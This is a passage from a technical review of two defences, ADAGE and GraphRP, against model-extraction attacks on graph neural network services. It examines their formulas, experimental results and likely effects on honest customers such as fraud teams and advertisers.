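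Swaps do less harm than noise for an advertiser that ranks users by score when the breadth of its queries is low, because every unswapped score remains exact. But a swap can move a user with a very low score to the top of the list. If few users resemble the advertiser's customers, even a handful of these errors will be a noticeable part of a short list.

The two formulas can distort answers by very different amounts for the same breadth of queries. The swap formula has no β, so on every graph the probability of swapping a label reaches 50% when a customer's queries cover half the communities. In the noise formula, β is set separately for each graph. On DBLP, a citation graph where β is 0.9, a customer with a breadth of 0.5 would have half their labels swapped but would receive embeddings with a noise level of only 0.002. An owner who sells embeddings from such a graph lets customers see a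 large part of it almost undistorted.

### Results on six graphs

Xu and colleagues tested ADAGE on the six graphs that Shen and colleagues had used, with the same four GNN designs and three kinds of output as in their own undefended attacks. The attacker knew the target's design and queried a quarter of the nodes in a separate query graph (226 on ACM). To measure accuracy for honest customers, they tested the defended model on three random communities from the test data. All results are averages over five runs.

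The table shows the results on ACM when the service returned probabilities. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Target design | Undefended target | Copy without ADAGE | Copy with ADAGE | Three honest tasks with ADAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 90.04 | 88.53 | 36.90 | 87.34 to 88.69 |
| GIN | 88.30 | 85.46 | 30.45 | 84.24 to 88.10 |
| GraphSAGE | 90.75 | 88.14 | 31.12 | 88.56 to 90.16 |
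| Graph Transformer | 96.72 | 88.30 | 32.27 | 94.42 to 95.62 |

ACM has three classes, so the copies did about as well as blind guessing. Copies trained on embeddings or projections did no better, scoring 23% to 36%. The honest tasks scored at most about four points below the undefended target, although they were scored on a single community and the target on the whole test set. This is a much better balance than fixed noise achieved in the same study, where noise strong enough to stop the copier also ruined the honest task.

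Of the six graphs, Amazon, which records co-purchases, most resembles a commercial service. On this graph, the defense cut the accuracy of a copied GAT from 91.07% to 40.60% when the copy was trained on probabilities, and from 80.41% to 13.39% when it was trained on embeddings. With probabilities, the honest tasks scored between 87.38% and 89.62%, about two to four points below the undefended target's 91.38%. Copies kept the most accuracy on Coauthor, where those trained on probabilities still scored 51% to 57%.

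The collapse with probabilities on ACM is larger than expected from the algorithm. An attacker who sends 226 queries can reach at most 226 of the 300 communities, if every query lands in a different one. Even in that case, the probability of a swap stays below 12% for almost all of the first 120 answers, and the formula implies about 77 swaps in total, or a third of the answers. If the queries fell at random on communities of equal size, they would reach about 159 communities and trigger only about 29 swaps, or 13% of the answers. Training tends to average out errors at that rate, so a copy should do considerably better than guessing.

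One possible explanation is that the experiment applied the penalty for the attacker's final breadth to every answer. At a breadth of 0.53, or 159 communities, this would swap about 65% of the answers. An owner running ADAGE on live queries could not do this, because the early answers would already have been sent. This possibility matters little for Amazon, where an attacker sends about 570 queries to a graph with 150 communities and would pass a breadth of 0.5 after roughly 100 of them. Most of the answers would therefore be heavily distorted either way.

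ADAGE also works for link prediction, in which the model estimates whether two nodes should have an edge between them, much as a service does when it recommends friends or products. Xu and colleagues grouped the embeddings of links with a standard clustering method instead of Louvain, so ADAGE doesn't strictly need graph communities. On Cora, the accuracy of a copied GIN fell from 76.05% to 32.94% when the model returned probabilities. Honest tasks sometimes lost more accuracy than they did in node classification. On CiteSeer, a GIN with an overall accuracy of 82.03% scored between 75.04% and 80.35% on the three honest tasks, up to seven points lower. Some of this gap may reflect how hard that group of links was to predict.

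### How much of the graph one honest task covers

The communities in ACM average only about two papers each. The table compares this with the other graphs. Its figures for nodes per community are calculated from each graph's size and the 20% share used for training.

| Graph | Modularity | Communities (K) | Training nodes per community | Breadth at full noise (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 0.15 | 300 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
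| Citeseer | 0.89 | 250 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Amazon | 0.74 | 150 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Pubmed | 0.77 | 300 | 13.1 | 0.9 |
| Coauthor | 0.67 | 300 | 23.0 | 0.9 |
| DBLP | 0.44 | 150 | 23.6 | 0.9 |

Xu and colleagues treat the wide range of modularity as evidence that ADAGE works on graphs with either strong or weak communities. They ran most of their detailed tests on ACM, which has the weakest communities. Sampling may have broken these up further. If the training graph keeps only edges between sampled papers, each edge has a 4% chance of surviving (0.2 × 0.2), and many papers probably lose all their neighbours.

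Such small communities make an honest customer's queries look widely spread. On ACM, a single honest task in the study covered about 20% of the communities, or around 60. Each query reaches only one community, so the task must have involved at least 60 papers. The randomly chosen communities that represent honest tasks are therefore much larger than the ones ADAGE counts, and a customer who stays inside one large community still queries dozens of small ones.

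This leaves limited room for a customer to grow. If a customer at 60 communities reached 34 more, the noise in the embeddings would rise to 0.05, the level at which fixed noise lowered accuracy on honest tasks on ACM by about one point. Another 26 would raise it to 1. B4B allowed more room, since honest customers filled less than 30% of the buckets and the noise reached its target at 80%. A commercial graph could also allow more room than ACM. A network of a million users in 300 communities would average over 3,000 users in each, and an advertiser's audience might fit into a few of them. Whether it does depends on how the owner sets K and how closely the communities match the audiences that advertisers want.

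Xu and colleagues also tested customers who query several communities. The table gives the accuracy on ACM when a customer covers one, three or five of the large communities that represent honest tasks.

| Output and target | One community | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, GAT | 88.69 | 88.10 | 86.79 |
| Embeddings, GAT | 87.94 | 86.85 | 85.84 |
| Embeddings, GIN | 89.61 | 85.79 | 85.02 |
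| Projections, Graph Transformer | 95.35 | 94.26 | 93.07 |

Accuracy fell by about two points in most cases and by 4.6 points at worst. These losses are small, but the test customers' queries can't have spread very widely. If each of the five communities covered a separate 20% of the graph, three of them would bring τ to 0.6, where the formula swaps 88% of answers. The formula predicts a fall of roughly two points when τ is 0.3. Either the five communities covered heavily overlapping parts of the graph, or most of them were much narrower than the example that covered 20%. The result therefore supports using ADAGE for customers whose queries spread somewhat more widely than those of a customer with a single task, but it provides little evidence about customers who work across half the graph.

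### Why a long-standing customer's answers get worse

The published algorithm adds communities to the set I but never removes them. A customer's breadth therefore never falls, so the service can get worse over time but not better.

Suppose a bank starts with a breadth of 0.2 on a service with the ACM settings and investigates one new community each week. After 60 weeks, its breadth is 0.4, the probability of a swap has risen from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 8, and the noise in its embeddings has grown a thousandfold. After another 30 weeks, the model swaps half of its answers. The penalty applies to every new answer, including those about accounts the bank has monitored from the beginning. ADAGE penalizes the bank as much as a copier who covered the same ground in an afternoon, even if the bank never asked a broad question on any single day.

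An owner could clear each customer's record at regular intervals, but a patient copier would benefit too. With a monthly reset on ACM, someone who queried 60 new communities each month would cover the whole graph in five months without exceeding a breadth of 0.2. Resetting records when the model is retrained would be more natural, because retraining produces new embeddings and communities and makes some of the copier's older answers out of date. How well this works depends on how much the model changes.

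### Replies from the designers

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that honest customers with very diverse queries may face stronger penalties. They argue that such customers are rare, because people who use GNNs for recommendation or fraud detection typically work within one region of the graph. They add that an honest customer who ranges more widely will still be penalised far less than an attacker, because the penalty curves are steep.

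The first part of this reply is a claim about how people use commercial services. The experiments can't settle it, because they used no advertising or fraud data and no query records from real customers. They show that ADAGE spares customers whose queries stay narrow, but not how many customers query this way. The second part follows from the formulas, as long as the customer's queries remain narrower than the attacker's.

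Xu and colleagues suggest that, instead of distorting answers, an owner could require customers whose queries spread widely to do extra computing work for each query. Dubiński and colleagues also list higher prices, delays and reserved disk space. These penalties would probably suit a fraud team better than swapped labels, since a slow or expensive answer is still correct. But a copier who accepted these penalties would also get correct answers, and an attack that needs only 100 queries might remain practical.

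Xu and colleagues also propose, without testing it, a weighted measure of breadth that takes account of how thoroughly a customer has explored each community. If a customer has sent q queries to a community of size n, the community's score is:

u = 1 − exp(−γ × q/n)

The setting γ controls how quickly the score rises towards 1. With γ = 1, a single query gives a score of 0.39 in a community of two nodes but 0.02 in a community of 50. The owner then takes a weighted average of these scores, which can give larger and denser communities more weight.

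The weighted measure would help an honest customer who sends only a few queries to each of many large communities, such as a bank following a few payments into each, but it would also help a thief who does the same. On DBLP, where communities average about 24 training nodes, 100 queries in 100 different communities give a breadth of 0.67 under the published measure. With γ = 1 and equal weights, the weighted measure gives about 0.03, so ADAGE would return almost exact answers to an attack that uses as few queries as the one Podhajski and colleagues demonstrated. Raising γ would catch more of these attacks but bring the measure closer to the published one. The weighted measure also doesn't solve the problem of long-standing customers, because a customer's query count in each community can only increase.

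## Distorting only queries that look unlike the training data

ADAGE penalises a bank for the range of its past queries, even if each query is ordinary. GraphRP, which Wen and colleagues presented at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2026, keeps no record of customers. It examines the graph in each query and distorts the answer only if the graph's structure is unlike the training data.

The idea comes from research on image models. According to *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019), thieves with little data of their own always send images unlike the training data, so an owner can answer unfamiliar queries wrongly and the rest correctly. This defence, called adaptive misinformation, greatly reduced accuracy in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark. Wen and colleagues argue that defences built for images fail on graphs because they ignore how nodes are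 connected. GraphRP therefore uses those connections to measure how unfamiliar a query is.

### Summarising the shape of a graph

GraphRP reduces each submitted graph to a short list of numbers:

- **Degrees.** The list includes the lowest, highest and average degree, and the standard deviation.
- **Clustering.** A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. GraphRP uses the average over all nodes, along with the graph's density and its diameter (the longest of the shortest paths between two nodes).
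- **Laplacian eigenvalues.** The Laplacian is a matrix built from the graph's edges and degrees. Its eigenvalues are numbers that describe how the graph hangs together as a whole. In the normalised version that GraphRP uses, they lie between 0 and 2, and the number of zeros equals the number of disconnected pieces.

Suppose one account pays three others that don't pay each other. The degrees are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the clustering is 0 and the eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1 and 2. If all four accounts pay each other, every degree is 3, the clustering is 1 and the eigenvalues are 0, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33. The two groups are the same size, but their summaries are clearly different.

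The eigenvalues matter most. When Wen and colleagues removed them, a copy's accuracy on MUTAG, the set of molecules, rose from 60.3% to 68.5%. Removing the degrees made little difference.

The summary leaves out the nodes' features, so GraphRP cannot distinguish two payment networks with the same shape, even if one moves ten dollars and the other ten million.

### From unfamiliarity to a distorted answer

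Before offering the service, the owner sorts the training graphs into five groups with similar summaries and takes the average of each group as a prototype. For a new query, GraphRP finds the nearest prototype and calculates the squared distance to it, d. A gate then converts this distance into a number between 0 and 1:

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (d − t)))

The threshold t starts at the 95th percentile of the distances for honest graphs, and training then adjusts it. If t were 0.5, a graph at a distance of 0.2 would have a gate value of 0.05, and one at 0.8 would have 0.95. The gate never closes completely. If t were 0.1, even a graph that matched a prototype perfectly would have a gate value of 0.27.

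The gate controls a shift that GraphRP adds inside each layer of the model:

new value = old value + α × λ × tanh(δ)

Each node has a list of internal values in each layer, and δ is a learned list of the same length. The function tanh converts each entry of δ to a number between −1 and 1, so no internal value can move by more than α × λ. If λ were 0.5 and tanh(δ) were 0.8 for some entry, the corresponding internal value would move by 0.38 when the gate value α was 0.95 and by 0.02 when α was 0.05. Every node in the graph receives the same shift.

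Wen and colleagues adapted this method from model reprogramming, in which researchers steer a trained model towards a new task without changing its weights. They train the shift by rewarding correct answers on the private training data and, on a separate set of unfamiliar graphs, answers that differ from the original model's by at least a chosen margin. The owner has to supply the second set, so the defence depends partly on how well the owner anticipates what thieves will send.

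### What the theorem guarantees

Wen and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much worse a copy performs than the original on honest data. In simplified form:

extra loss of the copy ≥ S − 2 × M × V

S measures how strongly the shift disturbs the model's answers to the thief's queries. It grows with the square of the gate value and is larger when the shift points in a direction the model's outputs are sensitive to. M is the largest possible loss on one answer. V is the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and attack queries, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

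The proof assumes that the loss is bounded, that the copy reproduces the defended model perfectly on the thief's queries, and that the shift is small enough for a local approximation to hold. The last assumption is harder to justify than it looks, because Wen and colleagues treat λ as a limit on the size of the whole shift, but tanh limits each entry separately. In a layer with 128 values per node, the whole shift can be about 11 times as long as λ (√128 ≈ 11.3).

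The theorem also guarantees nothing when attack queries are completely foreign, which is the case GraphRP is designed for. S approximates an average loss, which cannot exceed M, so the right-hand side of the bound can be positive only if V is below one half. When V is small, attack queries overlap heavily with honest ones and the gate should stay mostly closed, so the evidence for GraphRP has to come from its experiments.

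### Results on molecules and a social network

In the main experiments, the thief sent ten times as many queries as there were training graphs, and received probabilities in return. The table gives accuracy in percent. The copies in the first three rows use GraphSAGE.

| Dataset | Target, undefended | Target with GraphRP | Copy, undefended | Copy with GraphRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (molecules) | 94.52 | 93.19 | 76.5 | 60.3 |
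| ENZYMES (proteins) | 66.29 | 64.67 | 56.1 | 36.4 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 84.53 | 81.55 | 63.5 | 52.1 |
| OGB-MolHIV (molecules) | 71.50 | 71.25 | 79.2 | 58.4 |
| COLLAB (social network) | 69.87 | 69.72 | 69.8 | 62.5 |

On MUTAG, GraphRP improved on the strongest rival defence, which left the same copy at 71.2%. Sending more queries didn't help the thief much. On NCI1, the copy's accuracy levelled off at about 55% as the number of queries rose tenfold, because the shift isn't random and extra answers don't average it out.

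The distortion usually harms honest customers only slightly, but Wen and colleagues understate the harm. They report a loss of less than 2% and give NCI1 as an example, but their own figures for that dataset show a fall of 2.98 points.

The thief's choice of design matters as much as the defence. A copy of the MUTAG model that used a more powerful design, GIUNET, reached 93.4% accuracy without GraphRP and 78.2% with it. Even with GraphRP, the GIUNET copy was more accurate than the GraphSAGE copy was with no defence. GraphRP still lowered the GIUNET copy's accuracy by about 15 points, but a thief might find the resulting model worth having.

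On COLLAB, the closest of these datasets to advertising, the target lost almost no accuracy, compared with more than four points under adaptive misinformation. However, the copy lost only about seven points, the smallest drop in the table. On OGB-MolHIV, the undefended copy scored almost eight points higher than the model it copied, which is unusual and suggests that the two scores may not be comparable.

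### Honest queries that look foreign

The gate separated honest queries from attacks well, misjudging fewer than 6% of the honest ones. At 6%, a bank that submitted 10,000 groups of linked accounts would get 600 distorted answers. Some of these would still have the right label, since distorting the probabilities doesn't always change the top class.

The errors would fall on the customers with the most unusual graphs, and repeating a query wouldn't help them because GraphRP always gives the same graph the same answer. Its distorted answers also have confidence levels similar to those of genuine ones, so a thief can't filter them out, but a bank can't notice them either. Wen and colleagues tested the simpler option of refusing unfamiliar queries and found that GraphRP protected the model better and preserved more accuracy. A fraud team might still prefer a refusal, because the team would then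 know to send the case to a human.

In *Unifying Unsupervised Graph-Level Anomaly Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods of detecting unfamiliar graphs on 35 datasets, including COLLAB. Graphs that differed only slightly from the training data were harder to detect than very different ones. An owner who lowers the threshold to catch these slightly different graphs will also distort more answers to honest users.

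GraphRP also doesn't yet cover most of the localised tasks that a defence must not disrupt. It classifies whole graphs, such as molecules, while advertisers and fraud analysts usually need predictions about individual users or accounts. Wen and colleagues leave such tasks to future work, proposing to build prototypes from the small graph around each node. Money laundering detection is currently the closest match, because *The Shape of Money Laundering* (2024) introduces a Bitcoin dataset with labels for whole subgraphs, so a model can classify a group of linked nodes at once. Wen and colleagues did not test GraphRP on this dataset.

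### New fraud may look like an attack

In the GraphRP experiments, honest queries came from the same datasets as the training graphs. Real customers' data changes over time, and fraud changes because criminals alter their methods to avoid detection. *Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (2025) gives this as a reason old fraud labels become less informative.

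The best-known evidence comes from a public dataset released by Elliptic, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions. It contains 203,769 Bitcoin transactions in 49 time steps, about two weeks apart. In *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (2019), Weber, Weidele and colleagues trained several models on the first 34 steps and tested them on the rest. Every model did poorly after a dark market closed at step 43. Even a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) failed to catch new illicit transactions reliably, although the researchers retrained it after every step with the correct labels. *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs* (2022) reports a similar drop for GNNs, including ones trained specifically to cope with changing data.

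In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, Maganti (2026) found that a GraphSAGE model's average F1 score fell from 0.381 in steps 35 to 42 to 0.028 in steps 43 to 49. Maganti attributes this to fraud becoming rarer, not to fraud looking different. The share of labelled transactions that were illicit fell from 11.1% to 1.8% in a single step, while the overall distribution of transaction features stayed nearly stable. If that explanation is right, the remaining frauds resembled the old ones, and there is little reason to expect GraphRP to treat them as unlike the training data.

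Maganti's figures suggest that the rarity of fraud does not fully explain the model's decline. The share of frauds that the model caught fell from 54.2% to 8.7%. Rarity alone should not change this share much, because it counts only the frauds, although a GNN may also be affected when each fraud has more legitimate neighbours. In the last step, illicit transactions were back to 11.8% of the total, about the same as in training, yet the model caught only 4% of them. The frauds themselves had probably changed, which a comparison of all transactions could easily miss because most are legitimate.

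GraphRP may plausibly distort answers about fraud that creates new patterns of payment, though this is an inference and not a finding of any of these studies. The harm could be serious while barely affecting average accuracy. Suppose 30 of the 100 frauds among 10,000 cases have an unfamiliar pattern, and GraphRP changes the answers for all 30 to "legitimate". Accuracy falls by at most 0.3 points, but the bank misses 30 frauds that the model might have caught.

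There are also reasons to expect less harm. GraphRP responds to the structure of the graph around a transaction, so it may leave answers about new fraud undistorted if that structure resembles the training data. Elliptic transactions have 2.3 neighbours on average, and no two neighbours of a transaction are linked, so there is little variety for the structural summary to capture. *Temporal Graph Prototype-conditioned Conformal Prediction for Fraud Detection* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also notes that fraudulent transactions often sit among mostly legitimate ones, which could make their surroundings look ordinary. And if the undefended model already misses nearly all new fraud, as it did after step 43, distorting its answers does little further harm to detection.

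The danger is greater if the owner retrains the model to recognise the new fraud but keeps prototypes based on the old data, because GraphRP may distort answers that the model would now get right. The owner therefore needs to update the prototypes and the threshold along with the model.

Bayram and Cordy (2026) show in *Feature-Context Consistency* how badly an outdated threshold can perform. They trained detectors on legitimate Ethereum and Reddit accounts, set each threshold to flag 5% of them, and then simulated gradual change in the accounts' features. A detector that used only each account's own features ended up flagging 89% to 100% of legitimate accounts. One that compared each account with its neighbours flagged only 6.1% on Ethereum and 7.1% on Reddit, because accounts and their neighbours changed together.

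These rates don't apply directly to GraphRP, which ignores features. But Bayram and Cordy found that large changes in the graph's connections could move even the better detector's rate away from 5%, and that resetting the threshold on recent unlabelled accounts restored it. The owner of a GraphRP model could do the same with recent queries, if few of them came from thieves.

### Judging queries without a customer history

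Wen and colleagues argue that GraphRP's main advantage over ADAGE is that it stores no history. A thief can't escape the defence by opening a new account, and even the first query unlike the training data gets a distorted answer. GraphRP also works better for long-standing customers, since a bank that investigates ordinary cases for years never builds up a penalty. The check adds about 8% to the running time.

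Wen and colleagues incorrectly write that ADAGE blocks requests that look like extraction. Xu and colleagues describe a defence that gradually increases distortion as query breadth grows and never refuses an answer. Wen and colleagues did not compare the two defences directly because, they argue, the two operate under incompatible assumptions. It is therefore unclear which protects better for the same loss of usefulness.

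The two defences would harm different honest customers. An analyst with one unusual case would get an almost exact answer from ADAGE, as long as earlier queries were narrow, but perhaps a distorted one from GraphRP. ADAGE might instead distort the answers of an advertiser who studies many ordinary groups of users, while GraphRP would leave them almost exact.

Xu and colleagues assume that the thief has a graph from the same distribution as the training data, while Wen and colleagues assume that the thief has no such graph. Both kinds of thief are realistic enough that *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022), which introduced gradient redirection, includes them in its threat model.

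Wen and colleagues tested thieves whose queries were closer to the training data. When 10% of the private data leaked into the thief's queries, the accuracy of a MUTAG copy rose from 60.3% to 63.6%. When the thief generated graphs that imitated the structure of legitimate ones, it rose to 61.5%, although other results in the same paper show the imitator doing worse than an ordinary thief. In the leak test, most queries were still unlike the training data. A thief whose queries all came from the same source as the training data would keep the gate almost closed and could collect nearly undistorted answers without limit.

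## Are advertising queries narrow? Finding similar users in a social network

ADAGE keeps a model useful to an advertiser only if the advertiser's queries stay narrow. Xu and colleagues expect them to, and give Facebook's lookalike audiences as an example of such advertising.

Advertising queries are probably narrow for a local club that wants new members, but probably not for a national retailer, whose customers belong to communities all over the network, or for any company that has to search a whole population for the best matches. However, many advertisers never query the model themselves, so the owner can serve them without distorting anything.

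### How similar-audience advertising works

An advertiser starts with a seed list, a set of people who have already bought something or shown interest. The platform ranks other users by how closely they resemble the seeds and shows the advertisement to those at the top. Facebook's *Lookalike Audiences*, a guide for developers that the company updated in June 2026, describes the process:

1. The advertiser supplies a seed list of at least 100 people. Facebook advises making it as large as possible.
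2. The advertiser chooses a country and an audience size, from 1% to 20% of the people there. The "similarity" setting takes the 1% who most resemble the seeds, and "greater reach" takes the top 5%.
3. Facebook finds these people and returns an identification number for the audience.
4. The advertiser attaches this number to an advertisement, and Facebook shows it to the people in the audience.

The guide doesn't explain how Facebook measures similarity, but other platforms compare embeddings. According to *Finding Lookalike Customers for E-Commerce Marketing* (2023), which describes a system at Walmart, Pinterest trained one embedding model on activity across its whole site and then built a compact summary of each advertiser's seed list in the same embedding space.

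A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For embeddings of length 1, it equals the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose the seeds' average embedding is (0.6, 0.8). A user at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while a user at (1, 0) scores 0.6, so the first user ranks higher.

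### What graph models add on real platforms

GNNs suit this task because a user's connections reveal interests that a profile leaves out. The clearest advertising result comes from *LPS-GNN* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system built for the Chinese technology company Tencent. The largest graph joined the players of more than 30 games into one network of 867 million nodes and 114 billion edges. Tencent used the resulting embeddings to choose which users to target with ads for its games. Precision, the share of selected users who were good choices, rose from 0.36% to 0.41%.

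That is only five more people in every 10,000, but it is a 14% improvement over DeepFM, a widely used recommendation model. The task is hard, and precision is low even with a good model. Nearly all the selected users are poor choices, so a little extra error could cancel the gain.

Friend recommendation compares users in a similar way. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes a GNN for the Russian social network VK, whose graph has 194 million users and 28 billion friendships. The model gives each user two embeddings, one for receiving recommendations and one for being recommended, and scores a pair by their inner product. In a live comparison with VK's existing system, friend additions from recommendations rose by 16% and the number of people adding friends this way by 11.5%.

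*GiGL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 35 launches of GNN-based features at Snapchat in two years, across friend recommendation, content and advertising. GNNs are therefore well established on large social platforms, although the evidence that they improve results is stronger for recommending friends than for choosing whom to advertise to.

### Who sends the queries

Tencent, VK and Snapchat use the embeddings in their own retrieval and ranking systems. Each company is querying its own model, so it doesn't need to guard against theft by distorting the answers.

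An advertiser that buys a finished audience would also struggle to steal the model, because Facebook returns an identification number for the audience, not scores, embeddings or a list of names. The advertiser could still learn a little, because Facebook also sells slices of the ranking, such as the people between the top 1% and the top 2%. It could advertise to each slice separately, note who bought something, and work out roughly where those people rank. If 0.4% of people responded, the advertiser would have to reach 25,000 people to learn the rough ranks of 100, and those 100 would not be a representative sample.

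Extraction through queries mainly threatens an owner who sells scores or embeddings to an outside company, such as an agency that buys embeddings of a social network's users and does its own matching for clients. The agency receives the kind of output needed to copy the model, so the owner has a reason to use ADAGE. Buyers of lookalike audiences never receive the model's outputs, so lookalike audiences are a weak example of a service that needs ADAGE.

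### How far a seed list spreads

Suppose an agency works for a local sports club whose 200 members belong to five of a network's 300 communities. Looking up all 200 gives a query breadth (τ) of 5/300, or about 0.017, and ADAGE barely changes the answers for this customer, the kind Xu and colleagues have in mind.

A national retailer's customers may be scattered across the network almost at random. If there are K communities of equal size, the expected number that n random customers reach is:

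K × (1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ)

The table applies this to 300 communities, with the noise that ADAGE would add to embeddings under its settings for the ACM graph.

| Customers looked up | Communities reached | Breadth (τ) | Noise in embeddings (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 85 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 153 | 120 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 200 | 146 | 0.49 | 20 |
| 226 | 159 | 0.53 | 90 |

The last row also describes the thief in the ACM experiments, who sent 226 queries. A retailer that looked up 226 scattered customers would reach the same breadth and receive the same noise. Even a scattered list of 100 seeds, Facebook's minimum, has a breadth above 0.2, the breadth of an honest user's task on ACM. Facebook recommends at least 200 seeds for audiences based on people who responded to earlier advertisements, and a scattered list of that size would have a breadth close to 0.5.

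Even a partly scattered customer list can cause problems. Suppose 900 of a company's 1,000 customers belong to ten communities and the other 100 are spread at random. The company would reach about 92 communities, a breadth of 0.31, because one customer is enough to count a community as reached.

These calculations probably overstate the problem for two reasons. Communities in real networks vary in size, so random customers often belong to the same large ones and breadth rises more slowly. ACM also has the strictest noise settings of the six graphs. With the settings for Amazon's co-purchase graph, which has 150 communities, 100 scattered customers would reach a breadth of 0.49 but receive noise of only 0.005. But the noise would reach 1 after about 241 customers, and a national retailer has many more.

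### Do similar users share a community?

None of the studies described here measures how real seed lists spread across communities, but indirect evidence suggests that many lists are broad. *Real-time Attention Based Look-alike Model for Recommender System* (2019) presents a system for WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, that uses clustering and produces both global and local summaries of the seeds. The local summaries would add little if every list were one tight group. Facebook also warns that a lookalike audience may not share its seed list's gender or geography, so a local list can produce an audience that isn't local.

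In a real social network, many links can join users in different communities. Cheng and colleagues ran the Louvain method, which ADAGE uses, on several of Tencent's gaming networks. In five networks of 5 million to 52 million players, 15% to 53% of the links joined players in different communities. In a network of 157 million players, 70% did.

Modularity cannot exceed the share of links that lie inside communities, so it was at most 0.30 on this last network. That could be higher than ACM's 0.15, but it is well below the values for the other five graphs in the ADAGE experiments, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.89. If large social networks are generally like this, a user's friends will often belong to other communities, and so will customers gained by word of mouth.

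However, ADAGE counts each user towards the community whose centre is nearest in the embedding space, so two similar users can count towards the same community even if Louvain placed them in different ones. If an advertiser's seeds are all alike, the users who best match them will also have similar embeddings and may fall into very few communities. With 300 communities of equal size, the best-matching 1% of users could fit into three.

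Larger audiences can't stay that narrow. The top 5% would fill at least 15 communities and the top 20% at least 60, a breadth of 0.2. These minimums count only the people in the finished audience.

### Searching reaches further than the result

To find the most similar users, a customer also has to examine people who turn out not to be similar. *Learning to Expand Audience via Meta Hybrid Experts and Critics* (2021), which describes a later WeChat system, notes that traditional similarity methods compare every seed with every available user. With 1,000 seeds and a million users, there are a billion comparisons. The comparisons require no queries, but an agency that does its own matching needs an embedding for each of the million users. The agency's breadth would reach 1 long before it had collected them all.

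The agency could search a shortlist instead. For friend recommendations at VK, Utushkin and colleagues use the GNN to score only candidates picked by an earlier stage. But VK can use the whole graph to pick candidates, while an outside agency may know only basic facts such as age and city. A shortlist of women aged 30 to 40 could easily include people from every community, and 67 random candidates are enough to reach a breadth of 0.2.

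A city might match a handful of communities, and a local search would then stay narrow. So the size of the population a customer has to search matters as much as the seed list.

### What noise does to a ranking

Suppose a user's embedding has 256 numbers, the size of the hidden layers in Xu and colleagues' models, and a length of 1. ADAGE's noise is about as likely to point towards the original embedding as away from it, so the inner product of the noisy and original versions stays near 1. However, the noise in each number adds about σ² to the noisy version's squared length, which grows to about 1 + 256σ². Dividing the inner product by the length gives the expected cosine similarity between the two versions:

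1 / √(1 + 256σ²)

The similarity is nearly 1 when σ is 0.001, 0.89 when it is 0.0316 and 0.06 when it is 1. Even at a similarity of 0.89, users with close scores can swap ranks, as they do when an owner adds noise to class probabilities.

Two users might score 0.80 and 0.78 against the average of the seeds. If that average is accurate and has a length of 1, the noise in each user's embedding changes their score by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ. The noise in the difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of 1.41σ. When σ is 0.0316, the noise reverses the order of these two users about a third of the time.

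Recall at k measures the effect on a whole ranking. It is the share of all relevant users who appear in the first k places:

recall at k = relevant users in the top k / all relevant users

If 1,000 people would buy a product and 400 of them are among the 5,000 who see the advertisement, recall at 5,000 is 0.4. Ju, Collins and colleagues (2025) use this measure to test user embeddings in *Learning Universal User Representations Leveraging Cross-domain User Intent at Snapchat*, although their model is not a GNN. They mixed each user's real next action with 50,000 random alternatives and checked whether the model ranked the real one in the top 20. Recall at 20 was 0.483, and two changes to the model's design raised it to 0.522. They considered this gain promising enough to pursue.

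The next table shows how much recall ADAGE's noise could remove. The relevant users are the 1% with the highest scores before noise is added, and recall is the share of them still in the top 1% afterward. The calculation assumes that users' embeddings point in random directions and all receive the same noise.

| Breadth on ACM (τ) | Noise (σ) | Similarity to undistorted embedding | Chance of reversing 0.80 and 0.78 | Recall of the top 1% |
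|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.001 | nearly 1 | almost zero | 98% |
| 0.3 | 0.0316 | 0.89 | 33% | 53% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.06 | 49% | 1.5% |

At a breadth of 0.3, the advertiser loses almost half its best prospects. At 0.4, the ranking is hardly better than random selection, which would have a recall of 1%.

Noise could do less damage with real embeddings, which tend to form clusters, so the best matches may be further from everyone else than they would be with random directions. Longer embeddings also withstand noise better. If they were ten times as long, noise of 1 would leave a similarity of 0.53 instead of 0.06. Owners would have to measure the loss on their own models, but a close ranking should still break down before the embeddings look badly damaged.

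ADAGE adds more noise to the embeddings of users looked up later, because a customer's breadth rises during the search. With σ at 1, about one in five unrelated users would have an inner product above 0.80 by chance, so unrelated users whom the agency looked up late could push genuine matches off the top of the list. Cosine similarity instead shrinks the scores of heavily distorted embeddings towards 0, so good matches looked up late disappear from the list.

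### Why a correct label is not enough

A model can label every user correctly and still be of little help to an advertiser. Suppose it correctly labels a network of a million people, 30,000 of them as likely buyers, but the advertiser can afford to reach only 10,000. The labels don't show which of the 30,000 are the best prospects. If the advertiser picks at random, it will reach only about a third of the best 10,000 (a recall of 0.33), even though the model's accuracy is 100%.

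Class probabilities can rank users, but the ranking may not be the one the advertiser wants. *Reframing Audience Expansion through the Lens of Probability Density Estimation* (2023) points out that a classifier estimates how likely a user is to belong to a class, not how closely the user resembles the seeds, so the highest-scoring users might not be the most similar. In tests that used images of handwritten digits in place of users, an ordinary two-class classifier failed to pick out the most relevant examples.

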